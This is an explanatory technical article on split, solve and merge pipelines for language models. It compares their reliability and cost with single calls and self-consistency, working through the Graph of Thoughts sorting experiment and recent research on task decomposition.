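# Split, Solve and Merge Pipelines for Language Models: Reliability Against the Number of Model Calls

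## Model calls, repeated attempts and what they cost

A split, solve and merge pipeline uses a language model many times to complete one task. It divides the task into sub-problems, sends each one to the model separately, often more than once, picks among the responses by a score or a vote, and merges the chosen responses into one answer. To check a long contract, for instance, someone could give the model the whole document and a list of questions. A program could instead ask about one clause at a time, three times each, and keep the answers that came up at least twice. The second method takes many more requests, and whether it gives a better result depends on the task, the model and how the program combines the responses.

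*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt as an input that guides a model's output. A model call is one request, with one prompt in and one response out. Each response that a program draws for the same prompt is an attempt. Pipelines rely on prompt templates, which are prompts with blanks for a program to fill. *The Prompt Report* calls a series of templates a "prompt chain" when the output of one fills the blanks of the next.

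### From prompt to response

Models handle text in tokens, which are mostly short words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives a rule of thumb of about four characters or three quarters of an English word per token, so a 3,000-word report is about 4,000 tokens. (Anthropic's *Glossary* gives 3.5 characters for Claude, and the count varies by language.) The context window is the amount of text a model can draw on while it generates, including the prompt and the response so far. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists windows of 1,050,000 tokens, nearly 800,000 words, for its top and everyday models, though neither can write more than 128,000 tokens per response. Few tasks overflow a window of that size, so lack of room is seldom the reason to split a task today.

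A model generates its response one token at a time. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a name that comes from an analogy with statistical mechanics (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a 73% chance of being drawn. At T = 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. Because each token depends on all the ones before it, one unlikely draw near the start can lead to a different line of argument and sometimes a different answer.

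At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the most probable token every time (greedy decoding). Outputs can still vary between runs, although in theory greedy decoding makes them identical, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. Anthropic warns customers that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0, and the open model Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

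Repeating a model call can help when one attempt fails and another succeeds, but not when every attempt makes the same mistake in different words. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid test cases changed from run to run. Repetition can help on items like those ten.

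Users of some recent models cannot adjust how much outputs vary between attempts. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, and the setting has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. A pipeline built on such a model must rely on the variation the developer allows or vary the prompts.

### Written-out reasoning

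Wei and colleagues (2022) showed that models solve multi-step problems more often when the prompt leads them to write out the intermediate steps, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt usually includes a few worked examples. If a question asks how many cars are in a parking lot that held 3 before 2 more arrived, the model writes out 3 + 2 = 5 before giving the answer. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi et al., 2024) attributes the failures of plain prompts to the way a model generates text, left to right and one token at a time. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next tokens, so later steps can build on it.

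Reasoning models do this without any instruction. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, they generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before the visible response, and the customer can raise or lower the amount with an "effort" setting. On recent Claude models, the amount adjusts to the difficulty of each request, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens but charges for them as output. In a billing example on its developer forum, titled *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens on a 300-token answer, and the customer pays for about 3,300 tokens. At the $40 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for its top model, this output costs 13 cents, of which the visible answer accounts for just over one cent. A model can also reach its output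 limit while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for a call that returns no answer.

In early 2022, a single call often went to a model that wrote its answer immediately. A single call to a reasoning model already includes many of the intermediate steps that early pipelines were built to supply, so the advantage a pipeline showed over a single call in older experiments may disappear when the comparison is with a reasoning model.

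### Two baselines

The simplest alternative to a pipeline is a single call, in which the model gets the whole task in one prompt. The other standard alternative is self-consistency, in which a program gives the model the whole task several times and takes the most common answer.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) samples a batch of responses to a chain-of-thought prompt at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, extracts whatever follows "The answer is" in each, and returns the most common answer. The reasoning behind an answer does not affect the count. In the paper's example, a word problem about a woman who sells eggs, two of three responses reach $18 by different reasoning and the third makes a mistake and reaches another figure, so the vote returns $18. Wang and colleagues conjectured that voting works because different correct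 lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while incorrect ones lead to a range of answers.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B model got 56.5% right with one greedy response and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled responses. This is a large gain, but it took 40 times as many responses. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response did not help (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Voting also does not help a model that cannot do the task. Google's smaller LaMDA model scored 8.2% with either one response or 40 on a task that involves joining the last letters of words.

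Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Forty essays will all be different, so there will be no majority. Wang and colleagues thought the method could extend to open-ended writing with a good test of whether two responses agree.

### Calls, tokens and waiting time

The price of a run depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes, which providers charge for separately. Waiting time depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes one after another. The number of calls matters even when the number of tokens stays the same, because each call adds its own overhead and providers limit how much a customer may send at once.

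Suppose someone uses Claude Opus 5 to analyze ten documents of 1,000 tokens each, with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and the model writes 1,000 tokens about each document, including any reasoning. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for this model, which writes 52.8 tokens per second according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The table leaves out the calls that split the task and merge the results, and counts only the time the model spends writing.

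| Arrangement | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with all ten documents | 1 | 12,000 | 10,000 | $0.31 | 189 s |
| One call per document, all at once | 10 | 30,000 | 10,000 | $0.40 | 19 s |
| One call per document, one after another | 10 | 30,000 | 10,000 | $0.40 | 189 s |
| The same, each call also reading all earlier responses | 10 | 75,000 | 10,000 | $0.63 | 189 s |
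| Self-consistency, ten whole attempts at once | 10 | 120,000 | 100,000 | $3.10 | 189 s |
| Ten attempts at each document, all at once | 100 | 300,000 | 100,000 | $4.00 | 19 s |

Ten calls cost 40 cents whether they run in parallel or one after another, but running them one after another takes ten times as long. Calls can run in parallel only if none uses another's output. Self-consistency always meets that condition because its attempts do not interact, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A pipeline whose second step builds on its first must run those steps in order, and its input also tends to grow. In the fourth row, each call's input includes everything before it, which raises the input cost from 15 cents to nearly 38.

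The ten separate calls cost nine cents more than the single call, entirely because the instructions are sent ten times instead of once, which adds 18,000 tokens. Such overhead can be larger than it looks, because some of it never appears in the prompt the programmer wrote. For example, giving Claude the tools to operate a computer adds about 4,500 tokens to every request.

Providers charge less for repeated text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store part of a prompt for five minutes, and on Opus 5 it charges a tenth of the normal price each time a call reuses that text. In the example, this cuts the cost of the instructions from 10 cents to just over 2, and the total from 40 cents to 32. The discount applies only to requests that come after the one that stored the text, so ten calls that start at the same time may miss it.

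Customers can also pay more for faster responses or less for slower ones. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of work that can wait. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's top public model at up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price, $16 and $80 per million tokens instead of $8 and $40. OpenAI's everyday model costs a quarter as much as its top one, so four attempts with the everyday model cost the same as one with the top model if all the responses are equally long. Rate limits also restrict how many calls can run in parallel. OpenAI limits customers on its Build tier to a million tokens per minute, and the calls in the last row of the table use 400,000.

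### From chains of thought to million-step pipelines

Work on splitting soon followed chain of thought. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which one prompt breaks a question into simpler questions and a second prompt answers them from easiest to hardest. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, gave each kind of sub-problem its own prompt. Tree of Thoughts (2023) added search. The model proposes several next steps from a partial answer, the model or a person rates them, and an ordinary search algorithm chooses which to extend. Graph of Thoughts (2023) let partial answers merge as well as branch.

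Besta and colleagues surveyed these designs in 2024 and found them expensive to run and still confined to simple tasks such as the Game of 24, a puzzle about reaching 24 with four given numbers. In 2025, however, a system named MAKER used voting at every step of a problem more than a million steps long. By November 2026, Anthropic was advertising that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are further instances of a model that each take on part of a job. The model now does some of the splitting that a programmer once did by hand. Each subagent adds to the bill, so whoever runs them must decide, like the designer of a ten-call pipeline, when another call adds enough reliability to justify its cost.

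## A full pipeline, worked through on sorting

Graph of Thoughts, a pipeline design from 2023, is a good one to work through because anyone can check the answers to its main test. The task is to sort a list of digits from 0 to 9, with many repeats, into ascending order. Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) gave it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could not sort such lists consistently beyond a certain length. The usual mistake was a wrong number of repeats, such as five 1s where the input had six.

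### A plan that a program carries out

Before the run, a person writes down which operations to perform and in what order. Besta and colleagues call this plan a Graph of Operations, and it stays fixed during the run. Following the plan, a program fills in a prompt template, sends it to the model, extracts the list of digits from the response, scores the list and decides what goes into the next prompt. Each call gives the model only the text of that prompt, without the plan.

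For sorting, the plan imitates merge sort, which sorts short pieces and then combines them. The model first splits the list into pieces of 16 digits. It makes five attempts at sorting each piece, and the program scores them and keeps the best. The model then merges neighbouring pieces, making ten attempts at each merge, and the program again keeps the best. When only one list is left, the model receives it with the original input and tries to fix any mistakes, a step the paper calls refining.

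Besta and colleagues print the full plan for 32 digits. The settings for 128 digits come from *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026), which rebuilt the pipeline and listed its original branching numbers.

| Step | Calls for 32 digits | Calls for 128 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Split into pieces of 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort each piece, 5 attempts | 2 × 5 = 10 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Merge two pieces, 10 attempts per merge | 1 × 10 = 10 | 7 × 10 = 70 |
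| Repair the merged list | 10 | at least 1 |
| Total | 31 | at least 112 |

The seven merges for 128 digits take three rounds, which reduce eight pieces to four, then two, then one. Scoring and keep-best add no model calls because an ordinary function does both. The *Graph of Thoughts* code, published by SPCL, the laboratory behind the paper, can also run simpler methods. Its plan for a chain-of-thought baseline has three operations, which generate one attempt, score it and test it against the right answer.

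### The error score, by hand

Take the 16 digits 4 1 7 1 9 0 4 1 3 7 7 2 0 5 3 7. The split gives 4 1 7 1 9 0 4 1 and 3 7 7 2 0 5 3 7. Suppose the model makes three attempts at sorting the first half, which contains one 0, three 1s, two 4s, one 7 and one 9. The error score of an attempt is the sum of two counts:

score = X + Y

X is the number of neighbouring pairs in which the left digit is larger than the right. For Y, the program takes the absolute difference between each digit's count in the output and its count in the input, and adds up these differences for the digits 0 to 9.

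| Attempt | Output | X | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 1 4 4 7 9 | 0 | 1 (a 1 is missing) | 1 |
| B | 0 1 1 4 1 4 7 7 9 | 1 (4 before 1) | 1 (an extra 7) | 2 |
| C | 0 1 1 1 4 4 7 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program keeps C. If the best attempt at the second half is 0 2 3 3 5 7 7 7, the merge prompt contains both lists and instructions to compare their first digits, move the smaller one to the output, repeat until one list is empty, then append the rest of the other. The correct output is 0 0 1 1 1 2 3 3 4 4 5 7 7 7 7 9. A merge that dropped one of the four 7s would score 1.

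A score of 0 guarantees a correct answer, since a list in ascending order with the right number of every digit can only be the sorted input. The program can therefore recognise a correct attempt without an answer key, which is rare among tasks given to language models. Scores above 0 are a cruder measure. Writing a 4 in place of a 1 adds two points, because both counts are off, while misplacing a 9 at the front of an otherwise correct list adds only one.

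### One recorded run

The paper's appendix prints every response from a run on 32 digits. The model split the list correctly. Of its five attempts at sorting the first half, one was correct and the other four all left out one of the six 1s. For the second half, one attempt was again correct, and the other four included only three of the four 6s. A majority vote would have returned the wrong list for both halves. Keep-best returned the correct list both times because it chooses by a score that depends on whether a list is correct, not on how many attempts produced it.

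One success in five is a low rate. If every attempt had that chance of being correct, independently of the others, five attempts would include a correct one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Both halves would then come out right in 45% of runs, so the printed run was somewhat lucky.

The merge went worse, although both halves were now perfect. All ten merged lists lost at least one of the seven 1s. The two best were missing a single 1 and had no other mistake, so the program passed on a list with a score of 1. The model then tried ten times to repair it, with scores of 4, 1, 6, 3, 10, 8, 2, 5, 8 and 0. Eight of the ten repairs were worse than the list they started from. The tenth was correct and became the final answer, although the model's explanation above it listed eleven missing digits instead of one.

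Of the 31 calls in this run, 21 went to splitting, merging and repairing, and ten to sorting. A few lines of ordinary code can split a list and merge two sorted lists without mistakes, so a pipeline that used code for those steps would have had the right answer after the ten sorting calls. *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), describes pipelines as graphs in which some nodes call a model and others run a program. They note that when a step merges sorted lists, the largest error in its output need not exceed the largest error in its inputs. GPT-3.5 did not meet that bound here, as it merged two error-free lists into a faulty one ten times out of ten.

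### What the experiments found

Besta and colleagues ran the pipeline on 100 inputs per task with GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.0. They also tried the open model Llama 2, but it was usually worse and too slow to give enough samples. They compared the pipeline with a single direct call, a single call with chain-of-thought prompting, and two versions of Tree of Thoughts. Tree of Thoughts works on the whole list throughout. It generates a batch of attempts at sorting the list, keeps the best, then generates a batch of attempts at repairing that one and keeps the best again, repeating the repair step for a set number of rounds. The version with smaller batches and more rounds was usually cheaper and somewhat less accurate than the version with large batches and few rounds.

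| Digits | Compared with | Median error of the pipeline | Cost of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Cheaper tree | about the same | similar |
| 64 | Single direct call | 83% lower | much higher |
| 64 | Chain of thought | 65% lower | much higher |
| 64 | Cheaper tree | 61% lower | similar |
| 128 | Cheaper tree | 69% lower | similar |
| 128 | Larger tree | 62% lower | over 31% lower |

The pipeline's advantage grew with the length of the list. At 32 digits, splitting hardly improved on the cheaper tree. At 128 digits, the pipeline had lower error than the larger tree and cost less, which is the result the paper reports in its abstract. The pipeline also had lower error than single calls, but it cost many times as much. Part of that difference in cost comes from the choice to leave the chain-of-thought responses at their natural length.

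A pipeline of 112 calls can cost less than a tree of 100 because its calls are shorter. In the settings that Fricke and colleagues list, the larger tree for 128 digits makes 20 sorting attempts and then four rounds of 20 repairs. Each of these 100 responses contains all 128 digits, about 12,800 in total. The pipeline writes 16 digits per sorting attempt and 32, 64 or 128 per merging attempt, or about 4,700 digits in total with a single repair call.

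Fricke and colleagues also ran both methods again, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50 test lists of 128 digits. The tree made 18.4 mistakes on average and cost 15.9 cents per list, while the pipeline made 12.7 mistakes and cost 5.0 cents. The pipeline was again cheaper and more accurate. Its saving was larger than in the original result, at 69%, but it reduced mistakes by half as much, 31% instead of 62%. Some of that difference may come from comparing averages with medians, because a few very bad lists can raise an average a lot.

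These percentages measure how many mistakes remain, not how often the whole list is right. The pipeline brought GPT-3.5's output closer to a sorted list, but with an average of almost 13 mistakes per list of 128 digits, most of the lists were probably still wrong.

Fricke and colleagues also used an automatic search, with a cap on cost, to choose the branching numbers. The search cut the sorting attempts from five to two per piece, raised the merging attempts from 10 to 13, and added a second round of repair. The average number of mistakes fell from 12.7 to 12.1, a small change on 50 lists. The shift towards merging fits the printed run, in which the model had less trouble sorting short pieces than merging them.

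### Set intersection and keyword counting

The same plan works for other tasks that a program can cut into pieces. To find the numbers that two sets have in common, the pipeline splits the second set, has the model compare each piece with the whole first set, and joins the partial results. The score adds up wrong members, missing members and duplicates. Besta and colleagues tested sets of 32, 64 and 128 numbers. In the printed example, the model got one piece right in two of five attempts and the other in only one of five, so repeated attempts mattered. The merge only required writing one list after the other, and all ten attempts at it were correct, so nine of those calls were unnecessary.

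In keyword counting, the model counts how often each country's name appears in a text. The pipeline splits the text into four passages, eight passages or single sentences, counts the names in each part, and adds up the counts. The four-passage version repeats the count for each passage ten times. Shorter passages lower the cost only if the worked examples in every prompt get shorter too. On both tasks the pipeline made fewer errors than every baseline and cost less than the larger tree. Unlike the sorting score, the scores for both tasks compare an attempt with the correct result, which a user with a new problem would not have.

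### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also make a theoretical argument for merging. They call each partial result a thought and draw an arrow from one thought to another when the model received the first as direct input for writing the second. The latency of the final answer is the number of arrows on the path that leads to it. Its volume is the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced it, meaning those from which some path of arrows reaches it. They give every method the same total number of thoughts, N, and assume that each thought takes the same time to write. They use k for the number of separate chains, or of branches at each point of a tree.

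The two right-hand columns give the formulas' values for 46 thoughts, with five chains for self-consistency and two branches per point for the tree and the graph.

| Method | Latency | Volume | Latency, 46 thoughts | Volume, 46 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | N | N | 45 | 45 |
| Self-consistency | N/k | N/k | 9 | 9 |
| Tree of Thoughts | logₖ N | at most about logₖ N | 5 | 5 |
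| Graph of Thoughts | logₖ N | N | 8 | 45 |

A chain can use everything that came before, but the steps have to happen one after another. A tree is quick, but an answer at the end of one branch draws on nothing from the other branches. The graph in this analysis is a tree that branches out from one thought to 16 and then merges back, pair by pair, to a single thought. The final answer can draw on all the others, and the longest wait is eight steps. (The formulas ignore constant factors, which is why the graph's eight and the tree's five both count as logₖ N.)

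But the sorting pipeline does not have this shape, because keep-best discards most thoughts. In the printed run on 32 digits, the final list descends from four earlier responses: the split, the two sorted halves that the program kept and the merge that it kept. By the paper's definition, its volume is 4, out of a possible 30. The other 26 responses improved the odds of having something good to keep, but none of their text reached the answer. Under the plan for 128 digits, the volume is 16, out of more than a hundred. Volume also leaves out what the model reads in the input. A single call that contains all 128 digits has a volume of zero, even though it is the only kind of call in which the model sees the whole problem.

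The formulas give the tree and the graph the same latency, but the pipeline was faster than the tree when measured on sorting. When Fricke and colleagues ran the calls one after another, the tree took 452 seconds per list of 128 digits and the pipeline took 259. With every possible call in parallel, they took 39 and 30 seconds. The pipeline has more stages than the tree, at least six against five, but most of them produce short lists.

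### How much of this carries over

Sorting digits, intersecting sets and counting country names don't require a language model. Python sorts a list with a single command. In *Once Upon an Input* (2025), a switch determines for each question whether the model reasons in text or writes a program, and when the question was to sort a list of words, the switch selected the program for every model tested. Toy tasks are useful in research because their length is adjustable and a program can mark the answers exactly. But they can make a pipeline that depends on keep-best look more reliable than it would be on real tasks, few of which come with a score that is never wrong. The fourth task in *Graph of Thoughts*, merging several overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one, is closer to what an office might want. The model scored those drafts itself, rating each one three times for redundancy and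 three times for how much information it retained, so the evidence on that task depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

Besta and colleagues tested self-consistency but left out the results because, in their view, they added no relevant insight. That is a pity, because self-consistency is the obvious simple alternative to the pipeline. A majority vote would be of little use on long lists, because whole outputs seldom match exactly. But the paper describes self-consistency as returning the attempt with the best score, and that version would suit sorting well, since it would keep the attempt with the fewest errors. The first round of the larger tree does this with 20 attempts before the repairs begin, so the results include something similar. The tree also made about as many calls as the pipeline and cost more, which is decent evidence that the short pieces themselves helped GPT-3.5. However,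 the paper has no equal-cost comparison in which the whole budget goes to fresh attempts at the full list.

The model matters even more. GPT-3.5 was chosen because it was already the cheaper option in 2023, and the pipeline had so much to gain because GPT-3.5 struggled with lists of 64 digits. In early 2025, *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* reported that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters sorted lists of up to 32 positive numbers almost perfectly, while smaller models failed more often as the lists grew.

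*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven models on lists of 2 to 256 items, with one plain prompt per list. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine valid output format, correct order and faithfulness to the input, with long lists weighted most heavily. On ordinary numbers and words, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.984 and GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, scored 0.931. The two were statistically indistinguishable up to 128 items. On a set of control lists, some already sorted and some with every item appearing twice, GPT-4o scored 0.998. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored only 0.524 over all tasks, because it often reasoned for so long that it stopped following the instruction and returned an explanation instead of a list.

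On long lists, all the models still sometimes dropped items or added new ones, as GPT-3.5 had. A model can score 0.93 and still make a mistake or two on many lists. Lists of 128 digits are also a harder test of counting than lists whose items occur twice, because each digit occurs about 13 times. Still, newer models had overtaken the ones Herbold tested by the end of 2026, so a single plain prompt probably does better today than those scores indicate. Even with GPT-3.5, the pipeline did almost no better than the cheaper tree at 32 digits, a length the model could nearly sort in one call. For a model that can handle 128 items in one call, the pipeline's advantage at that length should shrink in the same way, and its 112 calls would be worth making only on much longer lists.

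## Splitting: why smaller sub-problems are easier, and where that ends

The sorting pipeline made fewer mistakes than single calls because GPT-3.5 sorted 16 digits much more accurately than 128. As a general rule, Besta and colleagues recommend dividing a task until the model solves each part correctly most of the time with one prompt, perhaps with a few rounds of repair. The run they printed did not meet this standard, since only one in five attempts at each half of the list was correct.

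A good split also needs partial answers that combine into a correct whole. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, and one part of the list contains 3, 5 and 9 while another contains 4, 7 and 8. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its part, the merge step receives 5 and 7 but not the right answer, 4. If each call returns its two smallest numbers, the merge step receives 3, 5, 4 and 7 and can find the answer. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to show that planning a split may require rewriting the question as well as dividing the input.

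### How reliable the parts must be

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, work out when splitting can beat a direct attempt. If the final answer is right only when every step is right, then

P(pipeline) = d × m × u₁ × u₂ × … × u_w

Here d is the chance that the model splits the problem correctly, m is the chance that it merges correctly, and u₁ to u_w are the chances that it solves each of the w parts. None of these is larger than 1, so their product cannot exceed d × m or any single u. The pipeline can therefore beat a direct attempt only if d × m and every u are higher than the direct attempt's success rate.

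A pipeline can meet both conditions and still do worse than solving the problem directly. For example, a model might solve a problem directly half the time, split and merge correctly 95% of the time each, and solve each of four parts 60% of the time. Every part is easier than the whole, but the pipeline succeeds only 12% of the time. To beat the direct approach, it would have to solve each part more than 86% of the time. Repeating each part could achieve this. With five independent attempts and a score that always recognises a correct one, each part would succeed 99% of the time and the whole pipeline 87%.

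The formula doesn't account for the model repairing mistakes. When Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues let the model fix mistakes while merging, it sometimes recovered from a failed part by solving the whole problem itself.

### Who writes the split

In Decomposed Prompting, a person decides how to divide a type of task and writes worked examples of the division into a "decomposer" prompt. Khot and colleagues illustrate it with a request for the first letter of every word in "Jack Ryan", separated by spaces:

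1. With the decomposer prompt, the model writes a first question, which asks for the words in "Jack Ryan". A program sends that question to a prompt that only splits text, and gets back Jack and Ryan.
2. The program adds this answer to the decomposer prompt, and the model writes the next question, which asks for the first letter of each word. The program sends one question per word to a letter-finding prompt and gets J and R.
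3. The model then asks for the letters to be joined with a space, and a merging prompt returns "J R".
4. The model writes an end marker, and the program returns the last answer.

GPT-3 had trouble picking a letter out of a word, so Khot and colleagues divided that step as well. One call lists the letters with their positions, and another picks the right letter. The pipeline makes 16 calls to produce two letters, counting the calls that write the questions.

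Khot and colleagues found that splitting the task into separate prompts kept accuracy close to 100% as the number of words grew, while chain-of-thought prompting got worse, even when its examples described exactly the same procedure in one prompt. They attribute the difference to better teaching, because a prompt for a single step has room for more examples of that step. A small split also helped on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where a second call that only extracted the final answer from the first call's reasoning raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6%.

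A split can also be recursive, dividing a problem into smaller versions of itself. To reverse a list, the decomposer halves it until the pieces are about three items long, reverses each piece and joins them in the opposite order. This brought a weaker GPT-3 model close to a stronger one that could already do the task.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues let the model decide how to split the problem. Their prompt tells the model that it manages workers who will not see the original problem, and asks for sub-problems that each contain all the necessary data. If one worker could solve the problem alone, the model must answer "This is a unit problem", and the program then has the model solve it directly. Otherwise the program repeats the prompt for each sub-problem. The model can also label a sub-problem P-1 and use its result in another, as in "Reverse the following list: {P-1}", and the program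 then runs P-1 first.

They tested this on Llama 3 70B with 100 problems of each size. The baselines used self-consistency to keep the amount of computation similar.

| Task | Worked examples in the prompts | Baseline | Splitting began to win between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word | Same task | Least-to-most prompting | 20 and 50 words |
| Join one letter from each word | Other tasks | Chain of thought | 10 and 20 words |
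| Replace words with their lengths, then reverse the list | Other tasks | Chain of thought | 5 and 7 words |

The task wording changed between the first two rows as well as the examples, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the examples alone. Splitting did not help below these sizes. Newer models can probably handle longer lists without splitting.

This design's weak point is that the model judges when a problem is small enough. Someone with many similar tasks can test which size works best instead. Xu and colleagues cut documents of 128,000 tokens into pieces of various sizes and tried each size on a few documents. On one set of questions, five documents per size were enough to find a size that scored as well as the best one from an exhaustive search, for all three models they tested. The best sizes ranged from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

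It also helps to start splitting before the model reaches its limit. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes experiments on nested plans, in which goal a contains goal b, which contains goal c, and so on. A program sent plans nested up to a set depth to the model in one call and split deeper plans across several calls. Success dipped for plans just short of that depth, which the model still had to handle in one call.

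### Why smaller problems are easier

The best recent evidence comes from joining small problems together, the reverse of splitting. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) picked questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three on their own. They put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them into one prompt, with the wording unchanged, and marked every answer. They measured the accuracy for each question alone in fresh runs, so lucky answers during selection cannot explain a drop.

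Accuracy fell on six of the eight sets of questions, and the two exceptions needed little reasoning. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when one prompt contained ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The questions did not depend on one another, and most responses filled less than a quarter of the context window.

The models were reasoning less about each question. Li and colleagues measured this in seven open models and found that the reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions, k:

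reasoning per question, compared with the question alone ≈ k^(−0.54)

The exponent is the median over models and datasets. At that value, a question gets about 55% of its usual reasoning when three share a prompt, 29% when ten do and 20% when twenty do. Total reasoning still rises, but ten questions together get less than three times as much as one question alone.

Long and short questions lost about the same share of their reasoning, but the long ones failed first. Suppose one question usually gets 2,000 tokens of reasoning and needs 400, while another gets 6,000 and needs 4,000. With ten questions in the prompt, they get about 580 and 1,730, so only the first still has enough. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the models single questions and cutting off the reasoning at the shortened length. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, but by more, which supports the idea that the missing reasoning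 caused the drop.

Li and colleagues do not know why models shorten their reasoning, and the effect varies between models. The median exponent for Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the open models, was only −0.15, which leaves about 71% of the usual reasoning per question when there are ten questions. The experiment used independent questions of one type, whereas the parts of a real task are usually connected. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same shortening when a question was part of a larger task, so the result probably carries over to some extent. Each model failed on a fairly consistent set of questions, but these sets differed a lot between models, so a split that suits one model may not suit another.

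The same experiment also gives a reason not to split everything, since easy questions got far more reasoning than they needed when asked alone. Li and colleagues used large groups for questions that could be joined without losing accuracy, and small groups or single calls for the rest. Excluding the AIME competition problems, where nearly every question needed its own call, this cut output by an average of 43% with no loss of accuracy. On the two datasets that needed little reasoning, joining questions raised accuracy for most models.

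The 43% saving depends on testing every question many times beforehand, which makes no sense for a question that someone asks only once. When a simple predictor guessed which questions were fragile from their text, the saving was 31%. For Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, the predictor saved almost nothing and lowered accuracy by 2 points. But putting questions in random groups of six lowered Opus 5's accuracy by only 0.9 points over the whole GPQA-Diamond set and cut its output by 18%, so a strong model can answer several questions at once with little loss of accuracy.

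Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a mathematical reason why small steps are easier. They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the chance of error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d measures how many independent ways the inputs vary. A series of smaller choices can reach the same N answers, and its chance of error is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. The table compares relative errors for d = 3, a value the paper uses for illustration.

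| Possible answers | Steps | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | One choice among 64 | 16.0 |
| 64 | Two choices among 8 | 8.0 |
| 64 | Three choices among 4 | 7.6 |
| 64 | Six choices among 2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | One choice among 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Two choices among 2 | 3.2 |

The best step size is a choice among e^(d/2) options, or about 4.5 here. Smaller steps add more chances of error than they remove, so splitting a task that is already small makes it less reliable. The theory covers steps within one response, and Nadgir and colleagues tested the error formula on an image classifier and artificial data. A pipeline of separate calls adds the risks of splitting and merging, so its best step is probably larger.

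### Where splitting stops paying

Every call needs instructions, and often worked examples, which don't get shorter just because the input does. So in Besta and colleagues' keyword-counting test, shorter passages saved money only when the examples were shortened too. For instance, 1,000 tokens of fixed text make up 20% of a prompt with a 4,000-token passage and 98% of one with a 25-token sentence.

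Splitting a task into parallel parts can make it slower. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the time to run all the parts in sequence with the time for the slowest part plus the overhead, which is the work each call repeats to understand the task and the work of making the results consistent. It measures all of these in predicted output tokens, because models are bad at estimating how long their work will take. Parts of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens take 9,000 tokens in sequence and 4,000 in parallel, so running them in parallel is faster if the overhead is below 5,000. With parts of 500, 500 and 8,000 tokens, the overhead must be below 1,000.

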